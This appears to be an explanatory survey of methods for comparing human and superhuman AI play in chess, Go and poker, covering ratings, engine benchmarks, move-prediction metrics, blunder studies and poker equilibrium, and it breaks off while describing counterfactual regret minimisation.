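# Comparing human and superhuman AI play in chess, Go and poker: what move-by-move evidence can and cannot show

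## Results, moves and the standards for comparing them

Computer programs now play chess, Go and poker better than any person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion in a 1997 match. DeepMind's AlphaGo later became the first program to beat a world champion at Go, and poker programs caught up with expert players from 2017 onward. Researchers call a program superhuman when its overall results are better than those of the best human players, but it can still choose a worse move than a person would in a particular position.

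An aggregate comparison of people and these programs uses overall results, such as win rates, ratings or average error. An action-level comparison is based on the choices both make in the same situation, one move or bet at a time. Players who score equally well may still make different choices.

Equal scores don't determine how often two players choose the same move. Suppose a person and a program face the same ten chess positions, each with exactly one best move, and both find it in eight. If the person errs in positions 9 and 10 and the program errs in positions 7 and 8, they play the same move in only six positions. If both err in positions 9 and 10, they agree in eight positions when their wrong moves differ and in all ten when their wrong moves are the same.

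High scores also force some agreement. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that two decision makers who are each right 95% of the time must be both right or both wrong in at least 90% of cases, even if they never make the same mistake. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this. If two players are right with probabilities p and q, and their errors are unrelated, they should be both right or both wrong in a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of cases. For the person and the program above, that is 0.68. Error consistency, written κ, is the observed share minus the expected share, divided by one minus the expected share. It is −0.25 when the two err in different positions and 1 when they err in the same two. It does not distinguish between different wrong moves in the same position, so it is a fairly coarse measure for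 chess. When Geirhos and colleagues applied it to image recognition, people agreed well beyond chance with one another about which pictures were hard, while agreement between people and neural networks was little better than chance.

Strong chess programs also choose different moves from each other. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) ran several programs on positions from human games. The strongest versions they tested of two leading programs, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, chose the same move in only 47% of positions. Some of those positions will have had several good moves, so choosing different moves need not mean that either program made a mistake.

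### How ratings and programs work

A rating estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. The best-known system is Elo. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A player rated 200 points above the opponent is expected to average 0.76 points per game. Each player's rating then changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 20 for most established players below 2400. A player rated 1800 therefore gains about 15 points for beating one rated 2000 and drops about 5 for losing. The moves themselves do not affect the calculation. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, so 1800 on Lichess, the website that supplies much of the chess data, is not equivalent to a FIDE rating of 1800.

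An engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves in order to win. Most engines search, meaning they look ahead through possible continuations. The version of Stockfish that McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested searched very large numbers of continuations quickly and scored positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, using rules that human experts had written. Leela, an open-source counterpart of DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses a neural network instead of these rules. One part of it, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability without looking ahead. Another part estimates who will win.

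Leela's search then explores one line of play at a time. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the rule for choosing which move to explore next. At each position on the way, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's estimated value so far, P is its probability from the policy network, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. Early on, the search mostly tries moves with high P. As n grows, the second term shrinks and Q matters more. The engine's final choice depends on how often the search tried each move, so after a long search the engine can play a different move from the one with the highest P. Any comparison with "the engine's move" is therefore a comparison with that engine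 at a particular search setting.

AlphaZero's network learned from games that the program played against itself, starting with random moves and using search. Training adjusts the network to predict both the moves that the search selected and the eventual winner. The better network makes the search stronger, which makes the next batch of games better. DeepMind (2017) described this loop for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The training uses no human games, so nothing in it pulls the program towards human habits. Axios's *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted DeepMind's researchers, who thought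 that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

The same sort of network can learn from human games instead. An imitation model, such as those of the Maia series in chess, learns to predict the move a person will play, good or bad. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one network design both to strengthen Leela and to predict human moves, so the design alone does not determine which kind of player results. In an engine's policy network, a probability of 0.3 is roughly an estimate of how much the search will favour the move, whereas in an imitation model it is a forecast that about three in ten people will play it.

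### Hidden cards and chance

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and nothing after the start depends on luck. (Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent.) Two people given the same position therefore have the same problem to solve, and we can give that problem to an engine too.

In poker, unlike chess and Go, chance deals the cards and each player sees only some of them. Luck can make a bad bet win or a good one lose, so separating skill from luck by results takes a great many hands. The value of a bet also depends on what the opponent would do with every hand they might hold. Jacob and colleagues note that the tree search described above cannot compute optimal play in games with hidden information. Poker programs called solvers instead approximate an equilibrium strategy, from which no player gains by departing alone.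 Such strategies are often randomised, for instance bluffing with a certain hand three times in ten, so an observer may learn very little from a single bet. Exploitability is measured for a player's whole strategy, not for single actions. It is the amount that an opponent who knew the strategy perfectly could win against it if it stayed fixed, beyond the game's equilibrium value.

### Three measures for a single move

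Loss per move is the value of the best available move minus the value of the move played, according to a benchmark, usually a strong engine. If the engine values the best move at +50 centipawns and the played move at +20, the loss is 30. For chess positions with few pieces, the benchmark can be a tablebase, a database that gives the true outcome of every such position. A loss of 100 centipawns matters a great deal in a level game but hardly at all when one side is a queen ahead. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore converted engine scores into win probabilities by counting how often people went on to win from positions with each score. They labelled a move a blunder if it lowered the player's win probability by at least 10 percentage points.

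Averaging the losses produces an aggregate measure again. In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan, who studies cheating in chess, said that average centipawn loss had a nearly perfect linear relation to Elo rating in his data, apart from some unreliable figures for players rated between 1600 and 2000. Average loss is therefore a useful gauge of strength, but it adds little information beyond the rating unless one examines the positions in which the losses occurred.

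Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a model's most likely move is the one the person played. For engines, researchers use the engine's chosen move. Many commentators felt that AlphaZero played in a more human style than older engines, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues found some support for this. Leela matched human moves up to 46% of the time and Stockfish up to 41%. These low rates, from two very strong engines, show that a program can lose almost nothing per move and still play differently from people most of the time.

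The measure is strict because it counts a different move of equal value as a miss. Regan uses a variant that accepts such moves, and *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) also counts a prediction as correct when the played move is among the model's top three. No model can reach 100%, since even the same player will not always make the same move in the same position, as Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2*.

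People choose different moves in the same position, so a model can be judged by how well it predicts the spread of their choices. This requires the probability that the model gave to the move the human played. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) average this probability over positions and call the result expected accuracy. The more common measure is negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p) over all the human moves, where p is the probability the model gave to each one. Lower values are better. A move contributes 0 when p = 1, 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01.

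In a hypothetical chess position, six of ten people move a knight and four move a bishop. Three models all rank the knight move first.

| Model | Probability of knight move | Probability of bishop move | Move-matching accuracy | Expected accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.01 | 60% | 0.33 | 2.20 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.00 | 60% | 0.60 | infinite |

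Move-matching accuracy cannot distinguish the three models. Model A describes these ten people best, and negative log-likelihood ranks it first. Expected accuracy ranks model C first, even though C rules out a move that four of the ten people played. This is a general weakness of expected accuracy, because a model maximizes it by putting all its probability on the most popular move. Negative log-likelihood is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Here that minimum is 0.67 rather than zero because the people chose different moves. Some studies report perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood. Model A's perplexity is about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely moves, and model B's is about 9.

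### Why researchers use games, and what they claim

McIlroy-Young and colleagues set three requirements for a model system, a setting for studying how closely AI matches human decisions. The AI must already be superhuman at the task, so that its own weakness does not stop it from matching people at any level. There must be many recorded human decisions, each with its context and the action the person took. The people must also range widely in skill. Chess does very well on all three. Engines had definitively passed the best humans by 2005, people played over a billion games online in 2019, and every serious player has a rating.

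The context of a move includes the clock as well as the board. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, found that the average human loss rose from 60 centipawns when players had more than half their time left to 136 when they had less than 5% left. Researchers who ignored the clock could easily mistake haste for lack of skill.

Go and poker fit the requirements less well. Jacob and colleagues used a collection of roughly 80,000 professional Go games, which provides plenty of decisions but covers a narrow range of skill. Poker records often omit the cards of players who folded, which makes their folds hard to judge.

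Researchers use these records to support three kinds of claim. The first is about quality, that one player's choices are better than another's. The evidence for it is either loss per move, which depends on the benchmark, or results, which depend on the opponents. The second is about similarity of behaviour, that two players tend to do the same things in the same situations. Move matching and negative log-likelihood are direct evidence of this, but the raw figures need a baseline. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that every model they examined predicted people better when one move was much stronger than the rest, such as an obvious recapture. Agreement on such moves is weak evidence that two players are alike.

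The most ambitious claim is that two players reach their moves by the same reasoning. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same output by different steps. They treat similar output, or similar errors, as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Even the necessary condition needs care in games, because two poker players with an identical randomised strategy will often act differently with the same hand. A mismatch on one decision therefore does not show that they think differently, though a persistent difference in how often they choose each action is much better evidence. If those frequencies match, concluding that the players think alike still requires evidence beyond the moves themselves.

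## Scoring human moves against perfect play and strong engines

Scoring a move requires knowing what the best move would have achieved, and for most chess positions nobody knows this for certain. But programmers have solved endgames with very few pieces by working backwards from positions where the game is over. Tablebases record whether perfect play from each of these endgame positions leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

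### Human errors in solved endgames

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to study human error. They extracted every position with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They defined a blunder as a move that turns a forced win into a draw or a loss, or a forced draw into a loss. A player who is already losing cannot blunder in this sense, so they dropped those positions. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by elite players.

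They call the share of legal moves that are blunders a position's blunder potential, β. If a position has 20 legal moves and 15 of them are blunders, β is 0.75, and a player who moved at random would blunder three times in four. Real players do far better. Their blunder rates roughly fit a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any one sound move as any one blunder, which gives

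blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the elite players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for the elite. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 38% and 8%.

Stronger players blundered less, as one would expect, but differences between positions mattered more than differences between players. Amateurs at every rating from 1200 to 1800 blundered less often at a given blunder potential than even the best of them did when it was 0.2 higher. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. (The two ratings come from different pools, but no plausible conversion would close a gap of that size.)

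Time had a similar but weaker effect. In games where each player had three minutes for all their moves, the blunder rate barely changed until about ten seconds were left, then rose sharply as the clock approached zero. Amateurs rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left blundered less often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4 than amateurs rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left did in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8. Players who spent longer on a move also blundered more often, even in the same position. The extra thought presumably didn't cause the errors, since players often think longer when they don't know what to do.

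Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual blunders. They built a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy, and adding information about the opponent's possible replies raised this to 75%. The players' ratings alone gave 55% and the time remaining 53%, and neither improved the prediction once the model had the features of the position. Another version of the task showed two positions and asked in which one White had blundered. The model was right 79% of the time, and the 720 visitors to chess forums who took the same quiz were right 69% of the time.

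Ratings are weak predictors of how well someone will play a single move. A player rated 1800 still almost always beats one rated 1200 because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. Ratings also predicted little partly because the positions varied widely, from ones with a single bad move to ones with a single good move. When Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed, in 25 common positions, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. Skill is therefore much easier to see when everyone has faced the same position, which is a good reason to compare people and programs position by position.

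Contrary to the general pattern, these comparisons also showed stronger amateurs blundering more often than weaker ones in several of the most common positions. The player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so there was no strategic reason to give up the win. The cause is unclear, but stronger players may have learned a rule of thumb that fails in these positions. A higher rating does not guarantee better choices in every position, even when the benchmark is perfect.

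### What perfect play cannot grade

A tablebase cannot rank two moves that lead to the same outcome. Suppose two moves both keep a draw, but human opponents go wrong 30% of the time after the first and 2% of the time after the second. The benchmark scores both as perfect, although the first is the better choice against a person. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that one could define a softer kind of blunder based on how often opponents err, but they used the stricter definition in their own study.

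The benchmark also doesn't measure how well someone plays lost positions, where a stubborn defender can still save many games, and the formula above treats turning a win into a draw the same as turning it into a loss. A more serious limit is that tablebases cover only positions with few pieces. Tablebases for seven pieces already take up more than a hundred terabytes, and a game starts with 32 pieces. Nearly all the moves that people find interesting happen long before a tablebase can be used.

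### Engines as the benchmark for whole games

For full games, researchers calculate the loss per move from a strong engine's evaluations instead of a tablebase. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, give an example from a professional game. The engine put White 0.95 pawns ahead if Black played the best move, with a knight. Black captured a pawn with the queen instead, and White's advantage rose to 1.14 pawns. Black's loss was therefore 0.19 pawns, or 19 centipawns.

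It is harder to say whether Black made a mistake. The engine's value is an estimate, and both moves may lead to the same result under perfect play. Anderson and colleagues avoided engines because a small loss in estimated value could reflect the player's error or the engine's.

A simple way to convert centipawns into win probability, so that losses in level and lopsided positions are comparable, is the logistic curve

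W(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

where x is the value in centipawns and k controls how steeply the curve rises. (Where draws are common, W is better read as an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win.) Take k = 0.004 for illustration. A player who loses 100 centipawns in a level position goes from 50% to 40%. A player who is nine pawns ahead and loses 100 centipawns goes from 97.3% to 96.1%. The centipawn loss is the same, but the first move cost about eight times as much.

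No single curve for converting engine evaluations into expected scores suits all players, because weaker players more often fail to win from good positions. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) notes that Lichess fitted its curve to games by players rated 2300, while Stockfish's comes from games the engine played against itself. Neither reliably predicts how a beginner will score. McIlroy-Young and colleagues used counts of actual human results, which suit human games better but still mix players of different strengths.

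### Ranking the world champions

The best-known early use of engine scoring was an attempt to compare world champions who never played one another. *Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) used a modified version of the program Crafty to analyse more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches, covering fourteen champions from Steinitz in 1886 to Kramnik in 2006. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss overall. Kramnik had the lowest in a single match, 0.09 pawns per move against Kasparov in 2000.

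Capablanca also had relatively simple positions. Guid and Bratko therefore estimated how each champion would have done if all had faced equally complex positions, and Kramnik came first on that measure. They also estimated that Kasparov would have outperformed Karpov if both had played in Mikhail Tal's complicated style. These adjustments matter a lot because the position strongly affected errors in the endgame data. But they are less reliable than the raw averages because they depend on assumptions about how a player would have handled positions he generally avoided.

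Many readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than the players it was scoring. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, the computer scientist Riis (2006) argued that the method rewards playing like Crafty rather than playing well. Crafty would by definition top its own list, and a much stronger program would rank lower the less it played like Crafty. Riis pointed to a bishop move that Kasparov played against Nigel Short in 2001. He considered it crushing and possibly the only winning move, but Crafty scored it as a loss of more than two pawns and did not rank it among its top twenty. On this view, Capablanca came first because his simpler style was easier for Crafty to analyse.

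A reply by Bratko and Guid, printed with Riis's review, used some simple arithmetic. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p, the computer finds it with probability q, and each position has n inferior moves that are equally tempting. If their errors are independent, the computer will approve of the player's move with probability

p′ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / n

With q = 0.7 and n = 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get estimated scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The estimates are much too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the player who is as weak as the computer gets no advantage.

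The argument depends heavily on the computer's errors being independent of the players' errors, which Riis disputed. If the weakest of the three players made the same errors as the computer, the computer would score that player 100% and rank them first. The formula shows that a weak benchmark can still rank players correctly, but it doesn't show that Crafty's errors were unrelated to the champions' styles.

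In later experiments, reported in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko varied Crafty's search from 2 to 12 half-moves and repeated the analysis with three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. Every program, at every depth, ranked Capablanca, a group of other champions used as a control, Euwe and Steinitz in the same order. Even a very shallow search, which plays much worse chess, was enough to separate them.

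The order was less stable for players who were close together. Karpov ranked above Kasparov at all depths with Crafty but below him with Rybka 3, and Fischer did considerably better with Rybka 3. Evaluations of individual positions also varied between programs. For one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca, ten programs or versions searching to the same depth gave values from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns. Averaging over thousands of positions removes much of this noise, but it does not help determine whether a particular move was a mistake.

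So Riis's objection is wrong for large differences between players but partly right for small ones. It also applies to any style that all four programs undervalue, because agreement among similar programs cannot reveal an error they share. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* argues more generally that average loss measures how far a player is from the benchmark engine, not how many errors the player makes. Guid and Bratko largely accept this. They warn that an average loss of 0.13 does not mean Crafty would gain a pawn on Kasparov every eight moves, and they use the scores only to rank players.

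### Allowing for the difficulty of each position

An average loss treats every position alike, so a player who has many easy choices will look better than an equally skilled player who has hard ones. In 2011 Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, proposed a way to take the available choices into account. They used an engine to evaluate the alternatives in each position and then modelled the probability that a player would choose each one. If p₀ is the probability of the best move and pᵢ that of another move i, the model is

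log(p₀) / log(pᵢ) = exp(−(δᵢ / s)^c)

Here δᵢ is the difference in value between the two moves, after a rescaling that shrinks differences when one side is far ahead. A drop from 0 to −1 pawns gives δ = 0.69, while a drop from +9 to +8 gives 0.11. The rescaling serves much the same purpose as converting to win probability.

The model represents a player's skill with two parameters, sensitivity (s) and consistency (c). A player with a small s notices small differences in value, and a large c sharply reduces the probability of serious errors. When two moves have equal value, δ is zero and the model gives them the same probability.

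Suppose the engine values the three moves in a position at +0.20, +0.10 and −0.80 pawns. With c = 0.5, two hypothetical players would choose as follows.

| Player | Best move (+0.20) | Slightly worse move (+0.10) | Serious error (−0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, s = 0.1 | 65.6% | 34.3% | 0.1% |
| Less sensitive, s = 0.3 | 56.5% | 37.6% | 5.9% |

The two players find the best move at fairly similar rates, but the less sensitive one makes the serious error about fifty times as often. Those errors would account for most of the difference in their results, and a count of best moves would largely leave them out.

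To rate a player, one finds the values of s and c that best fit the player's moves. Regan and Haworth fitted the model to large sets of tournament games by people with known Elo ratings, so s and c can be converted into an Elo rating. This is called an intrinsic rating because it is based on the quality of the moves rather than the results of the games. Regan later used this approach in cheating cases to assess whether someone had played far above their usual strength.

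The model still depends on the engine's values, which are its only measure of how attractive a move is. Two equally good moves get the same probability even if one is an obvious recapture and the other is a quiet retreat that few people would consider. This simplification is reasonable for estimating someone's overall strength but poor for predicting a particular move.

Other researchers have tried to measure difficulty directly. Guid and Bratko found that the larger the gap between the best and second-best moves, the more often champions found the best one. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, built a measure from the same gap. If Δ is the gap in centipawns, he assumes that a player finds the better of the two moves with probability

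p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ represents the smallest difference the player can reliably see. He takes Δ₀ to be about 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. He then follows the engine's preferred line for eight half-moves and adds up −log₂ p over all of them. The total, called entropy, is 0 bits when every move is obvious and 8 bits when every move is a coin toss. If the gap is 50 centipawns at each step, the line has an entropy of less than 0.1 bits for an expert and about 5.5 bits for a beginner.

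Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, about 64% of which had an engine evaluation within one pawn of equal. For experts, lines with more than 4 bits of entropy, which he treats as hard to handle, were concentrated in these balanced positions. For beginners and intermediate players, such lines were common across a wide range of evaluations, even when one side was well ahead. He concludes that an engine's evaluation often has little practical use for ordinary players because they could not find the moves that justify it.

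The conclusion is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Barthelemy used games between elite players to calculate how hard the lines would be for someone with an assumed Δ₀, and did not observe beginners playing the positions. The measure also counts a choice between two equally good moves as a full bit of difficulty, although either move would do. Blunder potential avoids that problem because it counts only moves that change the outcome, but it doesn't account for whether the bad moves look tempting.

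### Comparing professionals with an engine of their own strength

A more direct way to allow for difficulty is to give the same position to another player of similar strength. Strittmatter and colleagues did this with two versions of Stockfish 8. They scored moves with a version that looked 21 moves ahead, by the engine's count, and had an estimated rating of about 3150, well above any person. The other version looked only 12 moves ahead and played at about 2700, typical of a strong grandmaster. They gave this restricted engine every position the professionals had faced and compared its loss with the professional's.

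Suppose the stronger engine's evaluation is that a professional's move loses 10 centipawns and the restricted engine's move loses 30, so the professional did better by 20 centipawns. Hard positions tend to raise both losses, so the difference is less sensitive to difficulty than either loss alone. The difference also shows whether departing from the restricted engine's move helped or hurt, which a count of matching moves cannot show.

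The data covered 106,391 moves from tournaments between 2014 and 2017, by players rated at least 2500. Strittmatter and colleagues left out each player's first fifteen moves in each game, which professionals often prepare at home. In 60% of positions, the player and the restricted engine had the same loss. For the rest, they compared moves by the same player within the same game to see how the player's chance of doing better or worse than the restricted engine varied with the circumstances.

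| Circumstance | Change in chance of doing better than the restricted engine (percentage points) | Change in chance of doing worse (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| More than half a pawn ahead, compared with a balanced position | +0.1 (not significant) | +7.9 |
| More than half a pawn behind, compared with a balanced position | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| One more hour left on the clock | +3.9 | −2.5 |
| Ten more moves already played | −1.8 | −0.1 (not significant) |
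| Position takes the stronger engine ten seconds longer to search | +1.2 | +1.5 |

The professionals' departures from the restricted engine's moves were thus sometimes better and sometimes worse, and both kinds were more common in complicated positions. We should expect both kinds, because Strittmatter and colleagues chose the restricted engine to be about as strong as the professionals, and two equally strong players who err in different places will each outperform the other on some moves. The finding that the frequency of departures changes with the state of the game is more informative.

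Professionals did worse than the restricted engine more often when they were ahead. Strittmatter and colleagues mention that they may have relaxed, or may have chosen safe moves that gave up part of the advantage to reduce risk. Choosing safe moves for that reason would not be a mistake in any practical sense. A player who is three pawns ahead and wants to win has little reason to care about giving up 40 centipawns, but the scoring engine still records them as lost.

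The finding for players who were behind depends on the measure. They outperformed the restricted engine more often than in balanced positions. But when Strittmatter and colleagues measured the differences in pawn units, on a scale that dampened extreme values, being behind had a negative effect on performance. Apparently, players who were behind did better than the engine more often but fell further short when they did worse. This is easier to reconcile with an earlier result by Regan and Haworth, cited by Park, that the side standing worse makes larger raw errors. Counting errors and adding up centipawns can lead to different conclusions about the same games.

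Strittmatter and colleagues also found that faster decisions departed from the restricted engine more often but were associated with better performance. They suggest that experienced players recognise good moves by intuition. That may be true, but players choose how long to think, and they tend to move quickly when the right move is clear to them. The amateurs in the endgame data also blundered more often on the moves they spent longest on. Neither dataset can show that a player would do better by thinking less.

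Both benchmarks in this design are versions of Stockfish, so they share an evaluation method and probably some blind spots. Strittmatter and colleagues got similar results with Komodo, an engine with a more positional style, so the results are unlikely to reflect a peculiarity of Stockfish. This doesn't settle the more basic question of whether an engine's evaluation of a position predicts what will happen when people play on from it.

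### Engine-equal positions that favour one side

Park tested this directly in a preprint dated 29 July 2026, which has not been peer reviewed. He asked whether human results were also equal from opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluates as equal. To qualify, a position needed a value within 10 centipawns of zero after a deep search, and that value had to be stable as the search deepened. Players also had to have reached the position at least 1,000 times in the first half of October 2025 in his sample of Lichess games. Players reached the 1,661 qualifying positions 16.1 million times over the whole month, counting every one that a game passed through.

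One side might score better just because stronger players tend to be on that side. Park therefore estimated White's expected score from both players' ratings and the time control, and subtracted it from the actual result. The average difference for a position is its skew. A skew of +0.05 means White scored five percentage points more than expected.

Some positions will show a skew by chance. To check for this, Park randomly divided the players' accounts into two groups, kept only games in which both players belonged to the same group, and measured each position's skew in both groups. He then tested whether a position's skew in one group predicted its skew in the other. He compared positions only with others from the same opening family, because a whole opening may score well for one side.

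The slope of this relation was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.74. If a position's skew was 0.05 above its family's average in one group, it would be expected to be about 0.035 above in the other. A slope of zero would have meant that the skews were noise. When Park shuffled the positions within each family 1,000 times, no shuffle produced a slope as large as the real one. Random error in the measured skews lowers the slope, and after correcting for this he estimates that it is close to one. In the most popular positions, where he had the most data, the uncorrected slope was 0.94.

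The skews were mostly small, with a median size of 0.018, or about two percentage points of White's score. They favoured White in some positions and Black in others. In 71 positions, both groups had a skew of at least 0.05 in the same direction, roughly equivalent to a 50-point rating advantage. Some of these were sharp gambits, where one side may have to find several difficult moves, but others were quiet positions with no obvious trap.

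Park ran many further checks. Small differences in engine value within the 10-centipawn band explained only about 2% of the variation in skew within families. Leela, searching a fixed number of positions, also rated 1,660 of the 1,661 positions as roughly level by its own measure. Skews from October 2025 predicted those from June 2026 with a slope of 0.90, and the relation was just as strong among accounts that had not appeared in the October analysis. In some stricter tests the slope was lower but still clearly above zero. It was about 0.56 when Park kept only one position per game and 0.53 when he removed each account's general tendency to over- or underperform its rating. There were too few games at slow time controls to give a useful answer, so the evidence applies to fast online chess.

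These checks make chance and unequal ratings unlikely explanations for the skews, but they do not show that the positions are harder for one side. Players choose their openings, and those who choose a particular line may have studied it. If people who play a line as Black know it well and their opponents do not, Black will score better than the ratings predict in both groups of accounts and in both months, even if the position is equally difficult for both sides. Comparing positions within an opening family removes some of this selection effect, but players also choose between lines within a family.

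The clock data fit either explanation. In the 71 positions with the largest repeatable skews, the side that tended to do worse spent an average of 4.2 seconds on its next move, after adjusting for the time control and move number. The favoured side spent 2.5 seconds, and players in comparable positions with little skew spent 3.2. A side with the harder task should think longer, but the favoured side also moved faster than normal, as players would if they had prepared the line at home. Park says he cannot tell the two explanations apart with his data, and he has registered a follow-up experiment that would randomly assign people to play both sides.

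On either explanation, an engine value of zero does not predict that two evenly rated people will score 50% each. The value is based on both sides playing at engine quality afterwards, so it doesn't reflect which side will find the right moves easier to see or remember. This probably has little effect on a player's average loss over many games, because most skews are small and they run in both directions. It can matter more when judging a single choice.

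Suppose one move leads to a position worth +8 centipawns to the player and another leads to one worth −7. The engine records a loss of 15 centipawns for the second move, or about 1.5 percentage points of expected score on the illustrative curve used earlier. If human games from the second position favour the player by a further 1.8 points, the median skew, the two moves are about equally good in practice. If the skew is 5 points, the second move is clearly better. Park leaves open whether these extra points come from the position, in which case anyone who reaches it should benefit, or from preparation, in which case only players who have prepared will.

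## Poker, where a single action cannot be judged alone

A chess engine can value a move without knowing what else the player might have done, but a poker program can't value a bet this way, because the opponents' best response depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that a competitive player has to bluff (bet with a weak hand, hoping the opponent folds), but that bluffing all the time is a bad strategy. Opponents fold to every bet from a player who never bluffs and call every bet from one who always does. Good players therefore randomise, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy.

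Most of the research concerns Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. Players have a round of betting before any shared cards appear, then another after the first three (the flop), after the fourth (the turn) and after the fifth. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. If nobody has bet, the player can check, which means passing without betting. Players still in after the last round show their cards, and the best hand wins.

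### One bet on the final round

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, all the shared cards have been dealt, and one player can either bet 100 or check. Half the time this player has a hand that cannot lose at showdown, and half the time one that cannot win there. The opponent always has a middling hand that beats only a bluff, and can only call or fold if the player bets.

The bettor should bet every strong hand, so the only open question is how often to bluff. A call wins 200 chips against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 100 against a strong hand. If b is the share of bets that are bluffs, a call earns on average

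200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100

This is zero when b = 1/3, or one bluff for every two strong hands. A bluff wins 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if they call. If the opponent calls with probability c, a bluff earns 100 − 200c on average, which is zero when c = 1/2. These frequencies are an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing their own.

Against a bettor who bluffs at the equilibrium rate, calling and folding both earn zero, so the opponent's loss per action is zero for any mix of the two, including always calling and always folding. But both extremes are easy to exploit. The bettor can bet every hand against someone who always folds and win 100 each time, or stop bluffing against someone who always calls and win 200 with the strong hands, which come up half the time. Both plans earn an average of 100 chips per hand, compared with 75 in equilibrium, so both extremes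 have an exploitability of 25 chips per hand. A player who calls 60% of the time has an exploitability of 5.

To find this kind of weakness, an observer has to estimate how often the player calls. The number of observations needed to tell a 60% caller from the equilibrium rate of 50% is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 190

Telling a player who calls 60% of the time from one who calls 50% of the time takes about 190 observations. This assumes a test at 95% confidence with 80% power, which detects a real difference of this size four times in five. Telling a 55% caller from a 50% caller takes about 780. The observations must all come from comparable spots, with similar bet sizes and similar hands. If such a spot came up once in every hundred hands, the observer would need about 19,000 hands to detect the 60% caller.

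### Solving the two-player limit game

Researchers can calculate exploitability for the whole game in one form of poker, heads-up limit hold'em, where two players bet in fixed amounts and can raise only a fixed number of times. The game still has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially" solved it with a program called Cepheus.

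Their method is a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself many times. At each decision point, it calculates how much more each action would have earned than its current mix of actions did. An action's regret is the sum of these differences over all rounds. The program then chooses among actions with positive regret in proportion to their regret. In the betting example, a caller who folds too often builds up regret for not calling and starts to call more. Bluffing then earns less, so the bettor bluffs less, and the two strategies approach equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues' variant resets negative totals to zero, so the program returns to an action that has done badly as soon as it becomes useful. They ran 1,579 rounds on 200 computers over 68.5 days.

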